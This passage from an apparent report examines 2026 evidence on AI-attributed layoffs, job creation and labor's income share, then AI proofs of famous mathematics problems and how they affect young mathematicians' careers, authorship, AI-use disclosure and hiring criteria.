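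It doesn't show that they did, either. The best single estimate is a small gain for exposed occupations. The comparison also rules out much larger losses. A q of 0.39 is only about 1.1 times the benchmark, so if Meng and Chen's assumptions hold, AI has not eliminated twice as much work as workers say it saves them.

Those assumptions are demanding:

- An hour of AI use has the same effect on jobs in every occupation, whether a copywriter or an accountant is using it.
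- Time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's observed exposure. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, it seems to rise much less steeply. If that is also true of individual occupations, the comparison rules out even less.
- Without AI, employment in the two groups would have followed the same trend.
- Workers who lose exposed jobs don't move into the comparison group. If a dismissed bookkeeper starts working in a warehouse, one group shrinks and the other grows, so the gap overstates the loss.
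- The people who reported how much they use AI resemble the people in the employment data.

Meng and Chen also acknowledge that they made several choices after seeing the results, and the answer is close enough for such choices to matter. In one variant, which removes the employment trend of 2015 to 2019, they had at first ruled out the benchmark. After they ran the simulation many more times, the upper bound was 0.38 and no longer excluded it. The gap is wider in a similar comparison that ends in early 2025, where the upper bound is 0.45 and the benchmark is 0.35.

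In a separate analysis of 686 occupations, the estimate could exclude the benchmark only if the statistical error were 51 to 64 percent smaller. Meng and Chen want employment trackers to report how many hours people in each occupation use AI, because exposure scores are a poor substitute.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoff announcements give a more direct count, provided employers are right about the cause. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, adds up announced US job cuts and records the reasons employers give. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI figures from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

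| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer cited AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| Employer gave only other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

Job cuts that employers linked to AI rose by 160 percent, while all other cuts fell by half. Because of that drop, AI's share of the total would have nearly doubled, to 9 percent, even if the number of AI cuts had not changed. More than half of the fall in total cuts came from government, which had announced unusually large cuts in 2025.

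Employers have cited AI in 214,218 job cuts since 2023. The Economist estimates that American employers shed roughly 1.7 million workers in a typical month, for any reason. The AI cuts announced in 2026 average about 13,000 a month, less than 1 percent of that number.

The number of announced job cuts attributed to AI varies widely from month to month. In May 2026 AI was the top stated reason, with 38,579 of 97,006 cuts, according to CME Group (2026). It accounted for only 1,265 cuts in October and 20,992 in November. A few large companies can cause such jumps. In November the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The plan may therefore explain much of the November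 increase, and most of the jobs it would cut probably still exist.

Technology companies announced most of the earlier layoffs blamed on AI. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) lists the payments company Block, the social media company Snap and the software company Atlassian among those that blamed AI for large layoffs in 2026. The Economist writes that Block and Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, are replacing people with bots, while Microsoft and Meta are trimming staff as they reorganize around AI. In November the insurer Allstate also cited AI as a reason for layoffs. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts that month, more than in any month of the 2008 financial crisis.

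### Is AI an excuse?

Critics accuse some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Companies have a motive to do this, because investors may welcome layoffs that sound like a gain in efficiency but worry if a company admits that sales are falling or that it hired too many people during the pandemic. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) says in its headline that the labor data "isn't buying it". The article cites a test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast, which requires an employer's plan to name the work AI changes. For example, outsiders can check whether an insurer uses AI to read its claims forms, but they can't check a plan that mentions only an "AI-first future".

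A company can also cut jobs because of AI and give another reason. Amazon eliminated more than 30,000 jobs starting in October 2025, including 16,000 in a single round, while investing heavily in AI. According to Briefly, the company said it was reducing bureaucracy. Both explanations could be partly true, since companies often need to lay people off to pay for AI equipment before it replaces anyone's work.

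Layoff counts also miss jobs that companies leave unfilled. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say AI's effects are easier to see where companies merge roles or avoid hiring. If 500 clerks leave a bank in a year and it replaces none of them, it has cut 500 jobs without announcing a layoff. The number of jobs lost to AI could therefore be higher than Challenger's count, even if many of the companies in it are exaggerating.

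### What workers say happened to them

The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 employed American adults for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon between July 30 and August 4, 2026. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), Dixon reports that about 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. Roughly 6 percent had gotten a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and about 9 percent had received a promotion or advancement they believed was related to AI.

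Three percent of the sample is fewer than 40 people. That share of 160 million workers would be 4.8 million lost jobs, more than 20 times Challenger's count. Some of the difference must come from small employers and dismissals that never reach the news. But the answers about new kinds of jobs suggest that people also said yes too readily. Six percent of 160 million is 9.6 million, whereas Gad Levanon, an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, estimates that there are about one million AI jobs in the United States. Workers also often can't know why they lost a job, and 3 to 4 percent were unsure how to answer each question.

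The survey included only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and hadn't found another. This probably matters less than it seems, because unemployment was only 4.1 percent. If one in five unemployed people had lost a job to AI, including them would raise the 3 percent to about 3.7 percent. Including people who had given up looking would raise it further.

Fear of losing work to AI is far more common than reported job loss. The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, describes a 2026 paper by Hartley and colleagues that compared the two. People were more afraid that AI would replace them if their jobs were more exposed to it and if they spent more of the day using it, but the researchers found no correlation between exposure and job loss. Smith attributes the fear to people seeing AI do some of their tasks and underestimating what else they contribute. The losses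 they fear could also come later, since workers who see AI improve every few months may be worrying about 2028.

### Jobs that the AI boom created

The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about one million American jobs, compared with some 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023. Its two main calculations measure how far employment has risen above trend:

- Five industries involved in building data centers, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, had about 320,000 more jobs than broader trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest.
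- Professional occupations close to the AI boom, including engineers, software developers and data scientists, had about 730,000 more jobs than they would have had if they had grown only as fast as professional employment overall.

These total 1.05 million. The Economist accepts that AI did not create all of them. Power companies, for example, are also upgrading their grids.

The comparison with 200,000 layoffs is uneven because it counts every job above trend as a gain, but counts a loss only when an employer announces a layoff and blames AI. The Economist also reports that since January 2023, employment has fallen by roughly 15 percent among secretaries and administrative assistants and by about 10 percent among customer-service workers. In an occupation with three million workers, a 15 percent fall would be 450,000 jobs, more than twice the number of layoffs. Factors other than AI may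 have contributed to these declines, but also to the growth in other occupations. The Economist says the new jobs appear more than enough to offset weaker back-office hiring, but doesn't give a total for the jobs lost to that weaker hiring.

Goldman Sachs reached the opposite conclusion. It estimated that AI had reduced payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the past year, a total of about 190,000, and had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. It found job losses where AI is likely to replace people and job gains where AI is more likely to help them. The difference between the two estimates is smaller than it appears if this method misses most of the electricians who wire data centers.

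Companies' answers tend to support The Economist's view. In a Census Bureau survey that Smith describes, most companies reported that AI had not changed their total employment, and among the rest, more reported an increase than a decrease. But these results give each company equal weight, whether it added two people or cut 2,000.

Even if total employment has grown, the gains and losses fall on different people. Advertised pay for installation and maintenance jobs at data centers is about 40 percent higher than for comparable work elsewhere, but a secretary would have to retrain and perhaps move to take one. Building a data center also takes far more people than running it, so many data center jobs depend on construction continuing.

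### Labor's share of income

AI could also hurt workers who keep their jobs, by reducing the share of the economy's income that goes to employees. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times. That put 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share was below half.

One explanation is automation. When a company replaces a clerk with software, the clerk's wages become income for the company or its software supplier. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this the displacement effect. In the work Smith quotes, they add that new technology can also create tasks for people, which pushes labor's share of income back up.

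The AI investment boom could lower employees' share of income without AI replacing anyone. Suppose employees receive 50 of 100 dollars of income, and chip makers then earn one extra dollar of profit. Employees still receive 50 dollars, but their share falls to 49.5 percent. The share could also fall because gross income includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment, and AI chips become outdated within a few years. Weak hiring could lower it too, because employees with few other job offers are in a poor position to ask for a raise.

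Evidence on pay in jobs exposed to AI is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment company Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in occupations with high AI use after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The drop was largest among the lowest earners. By contrast, the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) cites a large January 2026 survey that found slightly higher wages in exposed occupations.

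Edlich and Slok estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That is a serious loss for a low-paid worker, but it would lower labor's share of the economy's roughly $30 trillion in annual income by about a tenth of a percentage point.

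## AI proofs and young mathematicians' career plans, 2026

Until 2026 mathematicians looked fairly safe from automation, as Frey and Osborne had predicted in 2013. Between May and November 2026, AI settled a series of famous open problems, and many young mathematicians began to doubt that they could have university careers.

### Seven months of AI proofs

In the first of these problems, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of dots on a page can be exactly one unit apart, at most, for a given number of dots. He thought no arrangement could do much better than a kind of grid, and he eventually offered $500 to anyone who settled the question. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved his conjecture. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, said it was a general model with no special tuning for mathematics and had no human input, according to The Washington Post.

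In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas, which turn one list of complex numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It said that if you can undo such a formula near every point, you can undo it everywhere. Days later, on July 24, the mathematician Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", as Howlett reports in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (2026).

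OpenAI announced ten more results in August, but The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* still described the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, as no more within reach of AI than of people. A few weeks later, on September 8, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem. The question was whether a smooth flow can ever break down under the equations that describe how liquids and gases move.

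The announcement started a dispute over authorship, partly because mathematicians had used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) collected the reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem because someone needed him to. Two days after the announcement, Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession "that might not even exist". The audience responded with anger and frustration.

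On October 6 OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. For beginners this was in some ways more worrying than Navier–Stokes, because few graduate students base their doctorate on a Millennium Prize Problem, but many work on less famous open questions.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to a known formula. Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) describes a four-page announcement accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The work took about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month earlier, Tao had guessed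 that people and AI would prove the hypothesis together around 2050. At almost the same time as the announcement, an Italian mathematician who had worked on the problem independently for nearly 12 years rushed out an unfinished manuscript.

### What universities pay mathematicians to do

Universities pay mathematicians to teach and do research. Besides proving theorems, their research involves choosing which problems to work on, explaining their results, and checking other people's papers for journals.

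In The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams divides research into three parts: coming up with a big question, finding a framework that breaks it into smaller questions, and answering those with proofs. Her First Proof project tested AI only on the smaller questions, because their answers are the easiest to assess.

The results of 2026 go well beyond that test. Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires first breaking it into smaller questions, so AI can now help with the framework as well as the proofs. But people had chosen the most famous problems decades earlier, so solving them is weak evidence that AI can pick a question worth asking.

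AI and other software also do part of a referee's job. Lean can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, though it can't judge whether the theorem is interesting. Explaining mathematics is harder to automate. After Alpöge published his code, mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a human-readable guide to it. AI can also teach students, but universities still employ people to teach courses.

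Proving theorems matters most for jobs because universities have mainly used proofs to decide whom to hire. After a doctorate, a young mathematician typically spends several years as a postdoc, a temporary research post, then competes for a tenure-track job, which can lead to a permanent professorship. *A Discrete–Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) cites earlier research showing that only some people with doctorates pursue academic careers and that fewer still get permanent posts. According to DeepTech, the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that being first to prove a theorem was still the main criterion for hiring and promotion until the end of August. Howlett writes that a few months before the congress, any one of the big AI results would have got a young mathematician a tenure-track job.

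A major theorem helped hiring committees identify exceptional mathematicians because few people could prove one. Suppose that ten of 100 applicants are exceptional, and that eight of those ten have a major theorem, as do five of the other 90. An applicant with a major theorem then has an 8 in 13 chance of being exceptional, or 62 percent. If AI enables all ten and 45 of the other 90 to prove one, the chance drops to 10 in 55, or 18 percent. A correct theorem would then be much weaker evidence that an applicant is exceptional.

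### A survey of 268 early-career researchers

Most of the mathematicians who spoke publicly about AI in 2026 already had permanent jobs, so three MIT graduate students surveyed early-career researchers (graduate students and postdocs). *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 responses from nearly 60 institutions, most of them American. About 85 percent of respondents were graduate students, and most worked in pure mathematics.

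The table gives the survey's main results. *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) and *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) took these results from the survey's charts. Each percentage is a share of the people who answered that question.

| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
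| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

The 70 percent in the first row are people who said their probability of staying in academia had fallen over the past couple of months, not people who plan to leave. Someone who went from 95 to 90 percent counts the same as someone who gave up entirely. If each of the 186 people who answered "lower" had gone from 60 to 50 percent, and everyone else's probability had stayed the same, the expected number remaining in academia would fall by about 19, or 7 percent of the 266 respondents.

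That question also didn't mention AI. The one before it did, so respondents probably had AI in mind, but some of the 186 may have been thinking of cuts to research funding. When asked the question that did mention AI, 81 percent said they had considered changing their plans because of it. Radar Digital reports that 8 percent had already decided to change them. That is between 17 and 21 people, depending on whether the 8 percent is a share of all respondents or only of the 81 percent.

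Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check and warn readers not to generalize about what mathematicians believe. They asked colleagues to forward a Google form to their departments, and the form also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. The survey therefore has no response rate, and upset students may have been more likely to reply, as with the surveys of illustrators. The three also say their own views may have influenced the questions and the choice of whom to contact.

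The survey was open from September 17 to October 8. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released its 700 solutions on October 6, and all came in before the Riemann proof. But respondents had just heard about Navier–Stokes, and the survey can't show how much of their gloom was a reaction to that month's news.

### Losing a problem to AI

If AI solved a problem they had worked on, 76.5 percent of respondents said they would be unhappy. Eighty-six people chose "very unhappy" and six chose "very happy". For people without permanent jobs, the concern is partly practical. A professor who loses two months' work to an AI proof still has a salary, but a postdoc may have lost the paper their next application depended on.

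Some respondents said AI was already affecting what mathematicians could publish. One had seen collaborators' papers "killed" by AI results on the same questions. Another said mathematicians could no longer publish partial results, because somebody might soon use AI to solve the whole problem. That removes a common way for students to get started, since they can often make some progress on a question they can't fully answer.

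The fear also makes people secretive. One research group showed unfinished work to a visiting graduate student, who then privately sent the group's head an AI-generated proof of one of the group's problems. (DeepTech reported that the visitor had agreed to work without AI, but in the original account only the group had.) Others said they had stopped discussing unfinished work or listing open questions at the end of their papers. Such lists have been a good source of first projects for students elsewhere.

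Many respondents use AI because they think their competitors do. Of those with a paid subscription, 62 percent pay at least part of the cost themselves. One respondent wanted field-wide limits on AI use and promised to follow them, but felt obliged to keep up in the meantime. Similarly, some designers adopted AI under pressure from faster rivals.

Of the respondents who described their use, 85 percent use AI to search the literature, 68 percent to look for mistakes and 54 percent to prove specific results. Only 13 percent had used it to generate complete proofs. So in early October most of these researchers were using AI for parts of a proof and doing the rest themselves, even as AI companies announced complete proofs of famous problems.

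Doctoral students may learn less if they hand even the small parts of their work to AI. The University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* explains that they build intuition by spending years on the details of technical arguments. One respondent got a first paper and a mentor by doing tedious calculations for an older student, and thought AI could now do them easily. Another said that asking AI to explain difficult arguments made it harder to work through the next one alone. These are individual impressions, but Anthropic's trial with junior programmers also found that participants learned less with AI help.

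### Would explaining AI's proofs be enough?

Some senior mathematicians think people could concentrate on the work that remains after AI has proved something. In a talk that Panidapu describes in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Tao divided the writing of a proof into generation, verification and digestion. Digestion means explaining a checked proof until a community understands it, for instance through talks, surveys or textbooks.

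According to DeepTech, more than half of the respondents would not want a career in mathematics if digesting AI proofs became the main creative task. This seems odd at first, because digestion is supposed to produce understanding, and respondents chose deep understanding and beauty ahead of solving problems as their favorite aspects of mathematics.

Many young mathematicians seem to think that they understand a proof only if they have struggled to find it. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can walk across and test every plank, but you don't know why the bridge had to be there if you have never climbed down into the valley. Struggling to find a proof can't be the only way to understand it, since mathematicians have always learned most of their mathematics from proofs that other people found. The same respondent answered that, with those proofs, they could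 at least talk to somebody who had gone through the struggle.

Others doubted that anyone would pay for digestion. One thought that tenured people were leading the conversation about it and found large-scale funding hard to imagine. AI may also learn to do this work. Some already use AI to understand papers faster, although another respondent's project had stalled for weeks over an AI-written paper that none of its human authors could clarify.

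Universities have not rewarded explanation much. In *It Is a Small Math Program*, D'Agostino (2026) argues that helping people understand mathematics is the skill whose loss would most harm the field, but says that those who put teaching first do so at their own risk. A young mathematician who spends 2027 explaining the Riemann proof is counting on hiring committees to change their criteria before the next application.

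### The optimists

A minority of the survey's respondents were pleased with what AI had done for them. One said it gave them a steady supply of ideas when they were stuck, and another said it helped them get stronger results faster. One respondent had never cared much about being first: "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

Some hoped that AI might lead universities to stop counting papers and start valuing good teaching, because a new theorem would no longer show much about its author. In *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026), Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, similarly complains that mathematicians had made heroes of colleagues for their technical skill and number of publications, and had raced to publish without asking what the work was for.

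Being more productive didn't always make people hopeful. One respondent could now work on several projects at once and spend more time on big-picture thinking, but expected AI to catch up in that too within a year.

Others found the job market impossible to predict. One thought it equally plausible that universities would need more mathematicians, to keep up with AI, or fewer. If demand is elastic, cheaper proofs could increase the need for people who can use them. But students and grant agencies fund most academic mathematics, and they don't pay per theorem.

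### Jobs and doctoral places in the 2026–27 season

No count of mathematics jobs for the 2026–27 hiring season seems to be available yet. For scale, *Academic Recruitment, Hiring, and Attrition during 2018–2019*, by Jahan, Barr and colleagues, shows that American departments were trying to fill between 791 and 849 tenure-track posts in mathematics in each of the five years to 2018–19. There were more posts off the tenure track. Hiring continues, and JBHE's *Mathematics Jobs* page lists a tenure-track post and several fellowships at the University of California, Los Angeles for 2027–28. A few advertisements can't show whether there are fewer jobs than last year.

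Doctoral places have become scarcer. Dartmouth College, which normally takes seven to nine new doctoral students in mathematics, announced in November that it would admit none for 2027–28. The official reason is a review of the department, and the college is also trying to cut $50 million from its spending. In an interview reported by the Chinese outlet 封面新闻 (2026), in *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生*, a Dartmouth mathematics professor who asked not to be named cited falling federal support for theoretical research and the college's changing priorities, and added that AI was challenging the traditional way of training mathematicians.

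The same professor estimated that each doctoral student costs at least $500,000 over five years. Not admitting a group of eight would save about $4 million, minus what the college has to pay others to do their teaching. AI may have made it easier to choose mathematics for a cut, but Dartmouth has not said so, and it had a reason to save money regardless of AI.

The other well-known case was clearly about money. Earlier in 2026, George Washington University suspended admissions to five doctoral programs, including mathematics, for 2026–27 so it could keep its promises to current students. The mathematics department has since said it will offer fully funded places again in the next admissions round.

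Doctoral admissions at 55 American research universities fell by 15 percent for the fall of 2026. The figure covers all subjects. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, blames uncertainty about federal funding. Universities make most of these offers by April, so the mathematical results that began in May can't have caused the drop.

Mathematicians were already worried about money. CMS Notes' *The Trump administration’s impact on mathematics* mentions a proposed 56 percent cut to the 2026 budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research. Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts* reports that cuts were eliminating graduate fellowships and postdoc positions, and that leaders of the American Mathematical Society expected young mathematicians to suffer most.

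Academic job markets can be bad even in subjects without AI proofs. Tenure-track openings in psychology and related fields fell about as sharply in 2025 as in the first year of the pandemic, according to The Transmitter's *Securing the academic pipeline amid uncertain US funding climate*. In linguistics, according to Deal's *Job market update, fall 2026* (2026), slightly more professor-track posts were advertised between July 1 and November 15, 2026 than a year earlier, but it was still the third-worst start to an academic year on record. If mathematics posts turn out to have fallen, researchers should subtract the fall in subjects like these before blaming AI. Linguistics is an imperfect comparison, since language models may have affected it too.

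Even a reliable count of jobs for 2026–27 would come too early to settle whether AI proofs are affecting hiring. Departments often get permission to hire months before they advertise, so many of this season's jobs probably reflect budgets set before the Navier–Stokes result.

### Lost tasks and lost jobs

AI has taken over some tasks early-career mathematicians used to do, but there is no good evidence yet that many of them have lost jobs to it. The most direct threat is to research posts. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI for a professor and paying a postdoc $40,000 a year. DeepTech reported that nearly 70 percent of respondents worried that money for mathematics would move to private AI labs.

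In October the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and science, announced a $15 million program with OpenAI and Anthropic. It will pay for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and work on common standards. One commenter on Tao's blog estimated that the same amount would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

Posts that involve a lot of teaching are safer for now, because AI that proves theorems can't replace a calculus teacher. DeepTech expects the demand for teaching to protect the current generation for a few years. In many departments graduate students teach the introductory courses cheaply, so a department that cuts doctoral places has to find other teachers.

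If many young mathematicians leave by choice, those who stay could face less competition. For example, if 100 people apply for 20 posts, each has a 20 percent chance. If posts then fall by a quarter and applicants by 30 percent, 70 people compete for 15 posts, and the chance rises slightly, to 21 percent. The field would still have lost 30 people, possibly including some of the best, who may have the most attractive offers elsewhere.

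Some young mathematicians are leaving for reasons other than job prospects. In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), an anonymous doctoral student who had planned an academic career announced plans to quit after finishing the degree. The student was heartbroken, but said the profession was turning into "something I did not sign up for" and that neither job security nor AI's superior mathematics was the reason for leaving. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, urged colleagues with secure jobs to read the letter, saying that many students think the same way.

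## How mathematicians are changing credit, publishing and hiring, 2026

Mathematicians referee each other's papers and sit on hiring committees, so they can change much of what counts as good work without outside permission. In 2026 they published declarations, open letters and essays arguing about how to do that. The clearest change in practice is that many authors now disclose their use of AI. No mathematics department seems to have announced new hiring criteria yet.

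### Two declarations and their critics

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came out on June 2, 2026, before most of the year's famous AI proofs. Sixteen people wrote it over eight months, after a conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the Edinburgh Mathematical Society welcomed it.

The document asks mathematicians to disclose the AI and other software they used for each paper, take full responsibility for mistakes, and find earlier work that AI has used without citing it. It also asks professional organizations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, because companies often announce results in press releases and blog posts. For example, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof model had solved three hard competition problems, but a journal didn't publish the methods until more than a year later, according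 to Scientific American.

The Leiden Declaration warns that AI may disrupt hiring and funding, and that students and early-career mathematicians are especially at risk. But it does not recommend how departments should choose people or how many they should employ. Bachman, in a piece also titled *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the declaration lists AI's dangers to society, such as mass surveillance, but none of its wider benefits. Even if fair, that objection does not undermine the rules on disclosure and citation.

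On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, issued *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They say rushed announcements leave no time to write up the ideas properly or credit the people whose work those ideas build on. More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by September 16. The medalists accept that the profession "will need to adapt to these changes in several ways" but propose no rules for journals or departments.

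Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, considers this a wasted opportunity. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians judge postdocs by their publication lists, and that after decades of rewarding output they now blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is the most serious objection for anyone looking for a job, because a postdoc can agree with the whole declaration and still need more papers than the other applicants.

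Other critics disagree with the medalists about what mathematics is for:

- Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. He gets free access to OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company.
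- Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies on the same Proofs and Prompts page as Doğan that ideas of mathematical understanding have changed before. He compares problem-solving to the skill of finding a ship's longitude, which satellite navigation made unnecessary. That may comfort people who care only about the answer, but hardly those who earn a living from the skill.
- The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar comparison in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (Gans, 2026). People used to discover books by browsing library shelves, and they gave up this treasured habit once they could search online.
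- András Juhász, an Oxford professor, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) to fearing for his own job. But he thinks many of his colleagues confuse that fear with the purpose of research, and that nobody should keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

### Letters to the Royal Society and to MIT

On September 16, 42 mathematicians who belong to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI emergency. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* is about the danger to humanity, not to jobs. As evidence, it cites the mathematicians' own experience of seeing AI go from the level of a strong student to solving open research questions within three months.

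The signatories of Green's *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026) included nobody with significant involvement in AI companies, to show that they were not promoting the industry. Terence Tao supported the letter but was ineligible to sign because he had collaborated with the industry, as he notes in his introduction to it.

About 500 other mathematicians later endorsed the letter. On October 29 the society hosted a conference on mathematics and AI, which about 300 people attended in person and 700 online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind.

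Brandenberger and colleagues first surveyed the mathematics graduate students in their own department at MIT and discussed the results in an open letter to the department. They then surveyed early-career researchers elsewhere. In their later article, they urge journal editors, hiring committees and faculty to take young researchers' worries into account.

One respondent to the wider survey was tired of hearing individuals' opinions and wanted official statements from departments, journals and funding agencies. Another feared that if hiring criteria stayed the same, the job market would become a "class struggle" between those who can afford the most powerful models and those who can't.

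### Who signs a proof that AI found?

A mathematics paper's authors get credit for it and are responsible for its mistakes. Mathematicians and companies now follow three practices when AI has done much of the work. The Leiden group wants to give credit only to people. OpenAI signs papers as a company, Quanta Magazine reported in November (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*). At Anthropic, Levent Alpöge shared credit with the model for the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) cites under the names "Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5".

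Naming the AI model as an author shows where the idea came from, but a model can't lose its reputation or its job if the proof is wrong. A company can accept responsibility, though its name on a paper doesn't show a hiring committee which employee had the ideas. The rule that only humans can be authors makes somebody answerable, but a person who only typed the question can get credit for the answer unless the paper also discloses what AI did.

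OpenAI is the author of the manuscripts it released in October, but it depends on outside mathematicians for work that authors normally do. It withdrew preprints from the release of 722 manuscripts, according to a Retraction Watch report listed in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Later that month, Tao's blog announced a community project to repair the manuscripts' incomplete citations and unclear proofs, as Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031*, a newsletter about AI in science.

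In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Max Weinreich proposes replacing authorship with co-ownership. Anyone who can show an author's level of understanding of a paper could claim co-ownership of it, even years after publication. Journals would decide how to test that understanding. Weinreich admits the tests would take an immense amount of time, since explaining one paper in full can fill a graduate course.

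### How many papers disclose AI use

The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Abrishami's analysis for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. About a quarter of the August preprints that disclosed AI use, or 6 percent of all preprints that month, credited it with a substantial contribution. By late November, about half of new papers disclosed AI use, according to Quanta's article on authorship.

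This rise partly reflects greater use of AI and partly greater willingness to admit it, but the figures don't show how much is due to each. In the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, about 85 percent of early-career researchers described how they use AI in their research. The survey and the preprint counts cover different people, and someone who used AI only to look up references may not think that needs disclosing. Still, the gap between the two suggests that some AI use goes undisclosed in many papers.

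So far, disclosure of AI use depends mostly on authors' honesty. Many journals and publishers have guidelines, but in *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed statements. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a professor in Ghent, spent a week in September opening every new preprint in two areas of mathematics. He recorded any AI statements and wrote politely to some authors about their duty to report their methods.

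Disclosure also gets harder to enforce if it puts authors at a disadvantage. A postdoc who expects a hiring committee to mark down AI-assisted papers has a reason not to disclose AI use, and no one can reliably tell from a finished proof whether AI helped.

### Judging people by what they understand

Several mathematicians want committees to stop relying on lists of theorems, but they disagree about what to use instead. Qi Guo, of Renmin University in Beijing, suggests in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) that committees ignore every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit only what is left, such as choosing the problem or inventing a concept.

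Weinreich asks departments to give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions and to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), the MIT mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch expect the field's "ownership culture", with its emphasis on who proved what first, to end. They would rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work.

Consider a student who spends three months proving a lemma that AI could prove in an hour:

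| Proposal | What earns credit | The student's lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Guo | Whatever AI tools can't reproduce | No credit for the proof |
| Weinreich | Work done without AI | Extra credit |
| Etingof and Gerovitch | Understanding shown to other people | Credit if the student can explain and discuss it |

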